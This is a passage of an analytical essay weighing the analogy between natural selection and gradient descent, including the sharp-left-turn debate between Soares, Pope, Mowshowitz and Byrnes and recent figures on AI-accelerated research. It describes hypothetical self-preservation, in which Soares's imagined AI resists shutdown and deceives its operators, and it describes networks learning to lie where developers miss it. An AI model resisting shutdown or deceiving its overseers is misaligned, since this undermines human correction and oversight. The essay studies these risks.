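| one mutant at a time competes with its parent | many variants compete at once |
| genomes do not mix | sex combines genes from two parents |

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. A large population behaves like the simple case if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. Sexual reproduction can even help, because it lets mutations spread separately. If each mutation is too small to affect the others, their effects add up to a gradient step. The assumption of constant fitness is harder to do without, and it often fails. The best colour for peppered moths changed with the soot, and many species evolve against rivals that are also evolving.

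Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a similar result for search methods based on a model from population genetics. The search tries many random mutations and takes the best. As the number of mutations grows without limit and their size shrinks towards zero, the best mutation approaches the gradient step. They think the biological model fits most closely when a network already performs well, as it does late in training or when engineers adapt a trained network to a new task.

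The noise in gradient descent differs from the noise in natural selection. Engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, so an unusual batch shifts every parameter that responds to those examples, and parameters that respond alike move together. Random mutations change parameters independently. A defender of the analogy might reply that selection also works from samples, because each generation faces only some of the possible winters and diseases. This could make its noise more like the noise from a batch, but someone would have to show that it does.

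The match is also too easy to produce to be informative. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any rule that favours improvements will follow the slope on average. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked online, in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, why people compare the two processes, and one person suggested the bacterium *E. coli* as a better match for gradient descent. It swims straight for longer when food is increasing and otherwise tumbles in random directions. This takes it towards the food, but few people would use this behaviour to draw conclusions about an AI system's goals.

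### One law for all learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the similarity as far as it will go. He starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which splits any change in an average into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \text{Cov}(w, \theta) + \text{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 centimetres tall and half are 20, with relative fitnesses $w$ of 0.8 and 1.2. The tall plants leave more offspring, so if offspring matched their parents, the average height would rise from 15 to 16 centimetres. The first term of the Price equation, the covariance of fitness and height, equals this one-centimetre rise. If poorer soil makes each offspring half a centimetre shorter than its parent, the second term is −0.5 and the average rises by only half a centimetre.

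Frank rewrites the first term as a slope multiplied by a variance, adds random noise, and obtains

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

The *force* $f$ is the slope of performance, the *metric* $M$ scales the step in each direction, the *bias* $b$ covers changes from other causes, and $\xi$ is the noise. Lande's equation is the special case with only the first term.

| | Force | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
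| Natural selection | slope of fitness | variances and covariances of the traits | differences between parents and offspring |
| Plain gradient descent | slope of the loss, reversed | one step size for all parameters | none |
| Adam, a common training method | slope of the loss, reversed | a separate step size for each parameter | momentum from earlier steps |

The law that covers natural selection and gradient descent also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method of optimisation. Frank says that it is "not an empirical hypothesis", and the Price equation holds by definition for any change in an average. A process that fits the law could therefore behave in almost any way. The law helps people compare algorithms, but they can't infer what goals selection or training produces from the fact that both fit it.

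The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative", because it labels the parts of an algorithm without showing whether evolution could carry it out. He also calls Whitelam's result "scientifically inert" for biologists, since its rule for keeping mutations comes from physics. His own derivation starts from an asexual population divided into lineages. Gradient descent counts as a faithful simulation of such a population if its noise has, to a first approximation, the variance

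$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

The variance of this noise is the variance that mutation adds in generation $g$, $\mu^2 I$, minus the growth in the lineage's variance $V$. Adam fails the test unless someone changes how its momentum works. Engineers do not normally add this noise, so ordinary training is not a simulation of evolution on Grimmer's account either.

### The same direction and different solutions

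Even a perfect match in direction would not determine which of several good solutions a process reaches. Suppose a system predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$ from two cues that always agree in training. When both cues are 1, the right answer is 2, so the loss is

$$L = (a + b - 2)^2$$

and any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 2 are perfect. Both slopes are always equal, so gradient descent from $a = b = 0$ ends at $a = 1$, $b = 1$. Now let a population start from the same averages, with three times as much genetic variance in $a$ as in $b$ and no covariance. By Lande's equation, $a$ changes three times as fast, and the population ends at $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$.

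Both reduced the loss at every step, and both now fit the training data perfectly. If the second cue disappears, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5. The red doors in the maze pose the same problem, because door and colour were cues that always appeared together. The starting point, the metric and the noise determine which solution is reached, and selection and gradient descent differ most in these details. By the four questions for an analogy, the proofs supply a vertical relation for the direction of small steps but not for the choice of goal.

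Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program mutated the small networks that drew them. The group trained the others by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The evolved network used one mechanism for each regular feature of the picture, whereas the trained ones used many disconnected pieces and mixed up unrelated features. Changing a parameter of the evolved network therefore varied the skull in much more sensible ways.

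The comparison does not show that gradient descent causes the disorder. Picbreeder's visitors were not aiming for a skull, while the trained networks had a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary methods with a fixed target to produce similar disorder. Each picture also shows a network's output for every possible input, so two networks that draw the same skull will respond identically to any input unless someone alters them. The result therefore concerns how networks might change with further training and is not an example of a network pursuing the wrong goal. Gradient descent may also be able to produce tidier networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a method that trains a network both to do its task and to make its internal representations easy for a second network to compress.

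### A narrow genome and a large network

Natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Natural selection changes which genomes are common. A genome guides the growth of a brain, which then changes its own connections as it learns. Gradient descent directly adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, more than 10,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,100 times as much as the genome.

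*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) concludes from this difference that training is much more predictable than evolution. Selection could influence motives only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns. The paper compares evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It would be unsurprising if that network picked up quirks nobody could predict from the outer objective, and people could infer little from those quirks about a network they had trained directly.

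This argument weakens the standard examples. A genome with no room for a list of nutritious foods may have had to rely on a crude proxy such as sweetness. A network trained by gradient descent can store many exceptions, so it has less need for crude proxies.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model could learn to sound friendly without being friendly, even though natural selection made some people care about honesty. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. Selection strongly favoured simple solutions because the genome has little room, too little for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent also has some preference for simplicity, but it has room for enormous numbers of conversational patterns.

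For example, suppose that lying is advantageous in 30 of 1,000 situations. The most advantageous policy is then one rule, "tell the truth", with 30 exceptions. A genome that can encode only a few rules about honesty may encode only "tell the truth". A large network can learn all 30 exceptions, but only if training rewards them. Training won't reward them if developers catch the lies in all 30 situations, but if developers miss the lies, the network learns to lie in those situations.

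The extra room therefore lets a network follow its actual rewards more closely. Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument when those rewards match what developers want, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger one when they don't. Neither account establishes what the network will do in situations it wasn't trained on. Researchers could test this by training some networks directly and others through a small program that generates their parameters, then comparing how honest they are in situations left out of training.

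A small genome can't fully explain human friendship, because lions have a genome of similar size and male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that friendship also depended on the particular conditions in which our ancestors lived.

### What corresponds to training?

Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to learning within a human life than to natural selection, because both gradient descent and human learning change the connections that determine behaviour. CuriousApe11 had suggested much the same. Selection shaped the brain's layout, its starting state and the rules by which it learns, and engineers choose all of these in AI. On this view, evolution corresponds to the engineers' design work, which includes choosing gradient descent as the learning rule.

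The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this was basically correct. He added that other scientists, including Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, give learning a smaller role in explaining the mind, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. Evolution's record matters more if a larger share of human motivation is innate.

On Byrnes's view, the taste for sugar reflects a mistake in the reward. The genome built a brain that finds sweetness rewarding, and the brain then learned to seek sweet things, as it should have. In the terms Hubinger and colleagues used, the human case then resembles an outer gap (between the designer's aim and the reward) more than an inner gap (between the reward and the learned goal), so its lesson would be to write rewards carefully.

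In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and that human learning corresponds to what a trained model picks up from its prompt. People can learn a skill from a few examples, and a trained model can often adapt at once when given a few in its prompt. Gradient descent needs a large dataset, and training a network on a new skill can erase an old one. Buckman also raises two objections to his own view: large models already have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby.

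Buckman's comparison works well for how much data each process needs, but less well for goals. A newborn has not yet learned most of what it will care about, while developers have already trained a model's behaviour in detail before it receives its first instruction. If developers build systems that keep learning for months after training, gradient descent will have produced a learner, as selection did, and evolution will be a closer match.

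### Upbringing and breeding

How people learn during their lives suggests that training mostly works. Barnett and colleagues point out that someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that what people learn from predicts both what they do and what they care about.

The example is less reassuring about behaviour than about opinions. Medieval Italian bankers lived in a culture that condemned interest, and many of them earned it anyway by disguising loans as currency exchanges. Upbringing also depends on the child's innate capacities. A dog in the same household never acquires a view on interest, because evolution did not prepare dogs to learn moral rules. A neural network starts without a child's social instincts, so parents' success with children shows only that direct learning can instil values in a brain that evolution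 prepared to learn them.

Selective breeding offers a different comparison. A breeder chooses both the trait and the surroundings in which animals show it, much as developers choose rewards and training tasks. Nobody chose either for our ancestors. Breeders also use the same equation as evolutionary biologists, according to *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*. In its simplest form, it is

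$$\Delta\bar{z} = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, taking mothers and fathers together, and $h^2$ is the share of the variation that is genetic. Suppose a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres a day more than the herd, but uses bulls of only average genetic merit for milk. Then $S$ is 5, and if $h^2$ is 0.3, the daughters should give about 1.5 litres more than the herd. The mathematics that links evolution to gradient descent thus applies equally to dairy farming, where farmers largely get what they select for.

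Breeding can fail too, as it did with the hens that laid well by bullying their neighbours. It can also fail because selection for one trait shifts others that nobody is tracking, through the covariances in $G$. A breeder is worse equipped than a developer in one respect, because she has to wait for useful variation and can act only through the genome.

The three comparisons lead to different predictions about a simple case. Suppose developers reward a model for accurate answers, and the users in training always approve of accuracy. The developers then deploy the model to users who prefer flattery.

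| Source of the analogy | What the model probably does |
|---|---|
| human evolution | It pursues something that accompanied the reward, perhaps approval, and flatters. |
| learning within a life | It stays accurate, because its training consistently taught accuracy. |
| selective breeding | It could do either, because the developers never chose between the two, and they can correct it by doing so. |

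The breeding analogy gives the least definite prediction, but it fits the equations best, since nothing in the training distinguished approval from accuracy. It also suggests that developers could fix the problem by writing training examples in which the two conflict and rewarding only accuracy. Our ancestors had no equivalent of these examples, because they never encountered sucralose while natural selection was shaping their taste for sugar. However, developers can write such examples only for conflicts they have thought of.

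## The argument from human evolution to sudden gains in AI capability

An AI system that gained many new abilities at once would meet many conflicts that its developers had not thought of. Soares expects this to happen, and his main evidence is how far humans outstripped other animals. People have built machines that fly faster and higher than any bird, and they have reached the moon, although natural selection never favored skill in rocket engineering. The intelligence that helped our ancestors hunt and make tools also worked for physics.

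Soares predicts that an AI will at some point make a similar jump and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. He calls this a *sharp left turn*, in which the system's abilities spread far beyond its training but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions correctly, so the company decides alignment was easy. After a sudden gain in capability, the AI can plan well enough to see that a shutdown would interfere with its goals, and starts to resist and deceive its operators. Like Yudkowsky, Soares thinks training pushes a system towards accurate thinking much more strongly than towards the goals its developers intend.

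The AI would not have to redesign itself, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. Some people had told Soares that humans might owe their lead to culture rather than better brains, but he chose not to argue the point.

### What culture saved

A year later, Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) developed that objection into an explanation of the jump in human capability. Pope argues that in most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only its genes, so what it learned is lost when it dies. Humans also pass on some of what they have learned.

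Pope estimates how much difference this made. Suppose that a brain makes two small adjustments per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. With about 31.5 million seconds in a year, one person's brain makes

$$2 \times (3.15 \times 10^7) \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

adjustments, while selection adjusts the species once. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of this learning, about 120,000 adjustments survive. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

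These inputs are guesses, and no common unit exists for measuring adjustments to a brain and to a gene pool. Pope counts them as equal and considers this cautious, because a brain probably learns more from each step. The estimate could still be too high, since one round of selection sorts the genes of a whole population, while most of what one person learns is already known to others. Even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would be about a hundred times faster than selection.

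On this account, brains could improve gradually and still produce a sudden jump once culture began to preserve learning that had always been lost. AI developers have no such loss to remove, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and the results stay in the model's parameters. They don't delete the results of billions of steps of learning each time they slightly adjust the design.

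Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like a generation dying. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If the factor is four, for example, all the earlier models together used

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

as much as the latest one. Even if developers could reuse all of that work perfectly, they would gain only a third more computing.

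Pope argues that to reproduce the sudden jump in human capability, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner process about a billion times more computing power than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried milder versions. One of them, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, trains a network to learn new tasks quickly and used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

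Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other manufacturers only have to avoid using landmines, and need not worry that cars in general tend to explode.

### How much evidence is left

Pope thinks AI could still progress rapidly if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture did, because neither would put a huge amount of previously wasted learning to use. He also expects developers to be able to study both in advance using existing systems.

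In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that these two routes closely resemble culture. An AI that improves AI training is like a person who works out how to teach others, and an AI that creates training data is like a parent who chooses what a child will learn from. He also asks why the inner process would need a billion times more power, when being better at the things that matter might be enough. Supervision may not help much either. Selection still acts on people whose cultures discourage having children, but culture now changes too fast for it to keep up.

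Pope answered that the conditions on his list apply only to a jump with the same cause as the human one. AI could advance quickly for other reasons, but a sharp left turn also requires the system's earlier good behaviour to break down. He added that the same cause can have different effects in different settings. More learning steps produce more progress in both AI and humans, but in AI this continues the present trend, whereas in human history culture suddenly allowed a vast number of extra steps to contribute to progress.

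Pope and Soares also disagreed about whether the sudden jump in human capability is evidence that learning processes generally tend to produce such jumps. Pope attributes to Soares the view that the human jump was nearly certain if learning processes have this tendency and very unlikely otherwise, which would make it strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks the effect of culture made the human jump nearly certain either way, so it is not evidence for the tendency.

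Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have considered a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the jump that did happen in human history must be evidence for one in AI. Pope considers such a steady history almost impossible.

The jump can count as evidence, as Mowshowitz says, and still hardly matter, as Pope says. Suppose that the probability of $G$ starts at 0.5, and that $J$ has a probability of 1 if $G$ is true and 0.99 if it is false. A steady history would have reduced the probability of $G$ to zero, but the jump raises it only to 0.503.

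This result assumes that Pope's explanation is correct. If it has only an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and $J$ would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance when $G$ is false, then

$$\Pr(J \mid \text{not } G) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.802$$

and the jump raises $G$ from 0.5 to 0.55. At even odds on his explanation, $G$ rises to 0.66.

One reason for doubt is that many animals imitate their parents, so some learning passed between generations long before humans existed. The decisive change may have been language, fire, large-scale cooperation, or the point at which useful practices began to spread and improve by themselves. Nobody knows enough about early human culture to rule these out, and some of them might have a counterpart in AI. The human case therefore gives modest support to the idea of a sudden jump, and Pope's title is too strong.

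### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too different from AI training to support detailed conclusions, but he still expects a sharp left turn. He replaces natural selection with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to have high inclusive genetic fitness, so she gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a taste for sweetness and an aversion to pain. She tested her design in Africa, left it running and came back in 2025.

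| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev designs the brain and its drives | programmers design the learning method and the rewards |
| a person learns during life | a system learns in training and afterwards |
| people run their own affairs for 100,000 years | AI systems work and make discoveries without close supervision |
| Ev finds video games, ice cream and birth control | programmers find motives and actions they did not expect |

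Byrnes attributes the change to a process in which people generate ideas, select the ones that work, and keep building on the results. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outside teacher. Experiments corrected their false beliefs, but no similar test corrected their desires when new options appeared. This process gives the analogy a vertical relation that doesn't depend on selection resembling gradient descent. An AI that could run the whole process by itself would keep creating situations that nobody had trained it for.

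Byrnes also argues that Pope's account covers only the start of science, whereas human abilities are still growing rapidly. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Pope's estimate concerns the speed of cultural progress, which would have stayed higher once culture began to preserve learning.

The evidence in this argument comes from human history, which is a single case. Ev's surprise adds no evidence, because Byrnes invented her and could have given her more foresight. Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, while programmers can test an AI, watch it and switch it off. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but he doubts that tests can give much confidence about a system that will later discover options it didn't have during the tests.

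Optimists reply that people can teach an AI their wishes about an action before it is able to take that action. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a deadly virus without knowing how to make one. Byrnes accepts this but asks whether the AI would stay motivated to respect those wishes as its ideas and options kept changing.

He guesses that the transition could take a couple of years, and he does not expect everything to change overnight. He insists that it has not begun, because today's models improve only when people give them more computing power, better data or new training methods. If he is right, the good behaviour of present models cannot settle the argument.

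### Looking for the causes in AI

Pope and Byrnes disagree about what will happen, but each names a cause that people can look for. Pope's cause is a large store of learning that a system repeatedly loses. A reader of his essay suggested that AI might now have something similar, because models reason at length about hard problems before answering. Another reader replied that developers, unlike natural selection, can train a model on the content of its reasoning as well as on the result. The model also keeps its earlier training when it starts on a new problem.

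The cause Byrnes proposes is the ability to keep learning without help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test that used a complex board game to measure whether AI systems get better with experience. The results suggest that they struggle to improve. This agrees with Byrnes's view that the transition had not yet happened, though a board game can't represent every kind of learning.

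The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the best score has risen steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

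Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves by how well each predicts held-out data. Three of the four measures of ability show strong evidence of faster progress, and two separate straight lines fit those three best. This pattern suggests that progress sped up once, because of a new kind of training, rather than reinforcing itself and continuing to accelerate.

More recent figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, differ. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing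 power did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this share very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the share is right, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old one.

The two sets of figures are compatible because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Estimates have also risen with newer models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates"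 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's estimate has several weaknesses. Infobae reports that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. When METR allows for such doubts, its range for the true speed-up widens to between 1.3 and 3. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removals make the work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

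Even if AI speeds up its own development, progress need not accelerate. Suppose that an advance takes 12 months and makes researchers 50 per cent faster, but also makes the next advance 20 per cent harder. If this pattern continues, each advance takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, times as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and any number of advances, including the first, would fit into five years. If each advance instead made the next one 60 per cent harder, the factor would be 1.07 and progress would slow down, even though AI was helping just as much. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

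Pope could say that these data fit the first of his two routes, since AI is helping with AI research but has only doubled its speed, and a 100,000-fold increase would take about 17 doublings. Mowshowitz had already answered that if AI took over research over a few years, the change would still be sudden compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation or the millennia of farming. He now thinks simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

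Soares could say that faster progress on well-defined tasks is not the event he described, which is a sudden spread of ability to new fields. He has said that he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he expects to recognise those levels only when he sees them. The figures are therefore a weak test of his view.

Byrnes can point out that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. But his account also makes a claim about productivity that evidence could refute. He suggested in 2025 that AI tools might make alignment researchers something like 50 per cent more productive, and argued that a tenfold gain would require AI that could run the whole process of discovery alone. Anthropic employees using its best internal model now say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats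 these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. If careful measurement confirmed a tenfold gain in alignment research while people still directed it, Byrnes would have to accept either that the transition had begun or that he had misunderstood what it required.

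## Whether the evolution analogy makes predictions

In October 2023 Soares published *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* on the forum LessWrong. He expected AI systems to care about odd correlates of whatever their training rewarded, and compared these with humans' evolved tastes in food, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. A reader, 1a3orn, asked why anyone still used this example and whether the comparison with evolution had ever helped anyone predict how training works, apart from predicting disaster. The comparison did not seem to explain how one training method differs from another or which solutions networks tend to learn, so 1a3orn saw no reason to trust its prediction of disaster.

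If selection and training share a vertical relation, that relation should have several consequences, and people could check some of them long before anyone builds a dangerous system.

### A list of parallels

One reader answered with about a dozen parallels. The table shows four of them, each with a comparison from outside biology that leads to the same expectation.

| Finding about neural networks | Parallel in evolution | Comparison from outside biology |
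|---|---|---|
| A network can fit its training examples too closely and fail on others. | A species adapted to one habitat does badly elsewhere. | A student memorises old exam papers. |
| Training on a second task can erase the first. | A species in new surroundings loses organs it no longer uses. | Someone records over an old tape. |
| A medium step size works best. | A medium mutation rate works best. | Someone adjusts a shower tap. |
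| Training on inputs designed to fool a network makes it harder to fool but often less accurate. | Resistant bacteria survive antibiotics but lose out to ordinary ones when there are none. | Armour protects a soldier and slows him down. |

Researchers knew about all four findings before anyone wrote the list, so the list contains no failed predictions. As with the researcher who saw outcome 7, the strength of the evidence depends on how many other findings the analogy would have fitted equally well.

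The first parallel provides almost no support, because overfitting also happens without selection, as it did with the cubic curve that went through four measurements and then missed the fifth.

Forgetting is a better case for the evolution analogy, which predicts it more accurately than a comparison with human learning does. Adults who learn a second language rarely lose their first. But genes and neural networks lose functions for different reasons. A gene that no longer affects survival decays because selection no longer removes its copying errors. A parameter that has no effect on the second task has a gradient of zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Networks forget because training on the second task changes parameters that the first still depends on. Someone who relied on the evolution analogy would have correctly expected forgetting but mistaken its cause, and might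 have looked for the wrong kind of remedy.

The best step size needs only arithmetic. In the model that predicts $2w$ where the right answer is 6, the best value of $w$ is 3, and each step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{\text{new}} - 3 = (1 - 8\eta)(w - 3)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, 92 per cent of the error remains after each step. With $\eta = 0.125$, the error disappears in one step. With $\eta = 0.25$, it changes sign at every step without shrinking, and with anything larger it grows. Any search that moves in steps towards a target probably works best with a step size somewhere in the middle.

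A more specific prediction would be more informative, but the analogy did badly on the one discussed. 1a3orn pointed out that engineers usually lower the step size during training, and knew of nothing similar in evolution. A defender replied that someone clever could have predicted this, because complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, and then asked whether smaller steps also help when a model does not become more complex. Smaller steps do help in that case. Statisticians have known since 1951 that a search based on noisy measurements can settle on the answer if its steps shrink in the right way, even when there is only one unknown number.

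Other readers discussed whether occasionally raising the step size would help, as a higher mutation rate might help a species that is stuck. One cited a 2023 proof that occasional long steps speed up gradient descent, but the proof covers only landscapes with a single valley, where gradient descent has nowhere to get stuck. The analogy can therefore explain a falling step size by appeal to complexity and a rising one by the need to escape, so it is a poor guide to either.

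The fourth parallel is the most interesting because it is not obvious in advance that resistance would have a drawback. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explained the drawback in networks by arguing that many of the features that make a network easy to fool are real patterns that people do not notice but that help it predict. A network that has to ignore them loses useful information. In bacteria, the drawback often comes from a protein that works less well, and further mutations can sometimes repair the damage without removing the resistance.

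The two accounts therefore suggest different results from longer training of the same kind. If networks are like bacteria, it should restore the lost accuracy without making the network easier to fool, whereas if Ilyas's explanation is complete, some of the loss should be permanent. Nobody in the exchange proposed this experiment, but it would test the kind of prediction that 1a3orn was asking for.

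The list also includes the claim that attackers usually win these contests. The evidence given is that evolutionary arms races are very common, which shows only that the contests occur. Infections are a counterexample, since most people recover from most of them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still thought that natural selection gives a mostly correct picture of how networks learn. He wrote that it helps explain how deep learning differs from simpler statistical methods, but not how two versions of the same training algorithm differ. 1a3orn partly agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about deep learning would do better to compare it with evolution than with a car or a rock.

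### When direct knowledge replaces an analogy

1a3orn's main claim was that even a little knowledge of deep learning *screens off* the analogy, meaning that direct evidence about the target leaves the analogy nothing further to add. If $T$ is a claim about the target, $D$ the direct evidence and $E$ the evidence from the source, then $D$ screens off $E$ when

$$\Pr(T \mid D \cdot E) = \Pr(T \mid D)$$

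Suppose a builder used the same type of pipe in two neighbouring houses, and it is equally likely to be lead or copper. The probability of contaminated water is 0.9 with lead pipes and 0.1 with copper. If the owner of one house learns that the neighbour's water is contaminated, the pipes are probably lead, and the probability that the owner's water is contaminated rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the owner then looks under the floor and sees copper, the probability drops to 0.1, regardless of the neighbour's result.

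Now suppose the owner cannot see the pipes, and a test that identifies the metal correctly 80 per cent of the time indicates copper. The neighbour's result then raises the probability of contaminated water from 0.26 to 0.65. An analogy can therefore still add a lot of information when the target is partly known.

In a reply to 1a3orn, one reader agreed that enough detail about deep learning would make evolution irrelevant, but said it is very unclear whether anyone has enough yet.

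The reply is wrong for some questions and right for others. Engineers don't need evolution to choose a step size, because they can try several and compare the results. But existing knowledge does not settle what a much more capable system would do with options that no system has had, because nobody can observe that yet. The house example also depends on both houses having the same builder, since the neighbour's water would be irrelevant if different builders had chosen the pipes independently. Selection and gradient descent do have something in common that bears on step sizes, but nobody has shown that they have anything in common that bears on the choice among goals that fit the training equally well, which is where the analogy could add the most.

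1a3orn argued that a mutation can change how a brain grows and so allow calculations with ten million sequential steps, if they use little energy. The networks of 2023, by contrast, favoured short calculations because an input passed through a limited number of layers. 1a3orn therefore thought it was a mistake to search inside them for the planners that Hubinger and colleagues had described. This argument relied on direct knowledge of networks, but it has lost some force because reasoning models now write out long chains of intermediate steps and use each one in the next.

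1a3orn recommended the brain to anyone who still wants an analogy. Researchers had taken several successful designs from it, including networks that process images somewhat as the visual system does and a method of replaying stored experiences that resembles what the hippocampus does in memory. 1a3orn knew of no comparable designs taken from evolution. The list's defender answered that people publish new designs but not general facts, so evolution might be good for prediction without inspiring any designs. This could explain why evidence for the analogy is missing, but it isn't evidence that the analogy makes good predictions.

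Another reader of *AI as a science* gave a different defense of the comparison, arguing that humans are the only real example of human-level agents and that natural selection is the only process known to have produced them. This makes evolution worth examining, but it does not show that AI training works like natural selection. The claim of uniqueness is also weaker than it was in 2023, since trained systems now do much more of the work that used to require people.

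Pope makes a related argument in his reply to Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He imagines one causal diagram for evolution and another for AI development, with some causes in both. Learning what happened in evolution should change expectations about AI only if it changes beliefs about a shared cause, and Pope thinks it does not, because culture already explains the human jump.

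Pope's argument differs from screening off, which requires evidence about the target. It is more like learning that the neighbour had used a dirty jug, which would explain the contaminated sample without any lead pipes. Mowshowitz objects that sceptics do not usually discard evidence just because they understand its mechanism and find that it does not apply directly to the new case. How much this objection matters depends on how certain Pope's explanation is.

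### Yudkowsky on surface similarity, and Ngo's question

Yudkowsky had himself attacked loose analogies in essays from 2008, written partly in answer to Hanson, who was using earlier economic transitions to forecast the effects of AI. Yudkowsky argued that a pattern in past cases is a good guide to a new case only when the same causes produce both. For example, a student can estimate how long an essay will take from how long earlier essays took. He contrasted this kind of estimate with an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates claims that opposites come from opposites. Socrates reasons that the living must come from the dead because waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. This analogy fails because the causes that wake a sleeping person don't bring a dead one back to life.

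By this standard, resemblance is not enough to support the ice cream example. Yudkowsky and Soares name a common cause, that both processes select only on results, but they don't provide evidence about how each process selects among goals that produce equally good results. Yudkowsky has demanded that kind of evidence from others.

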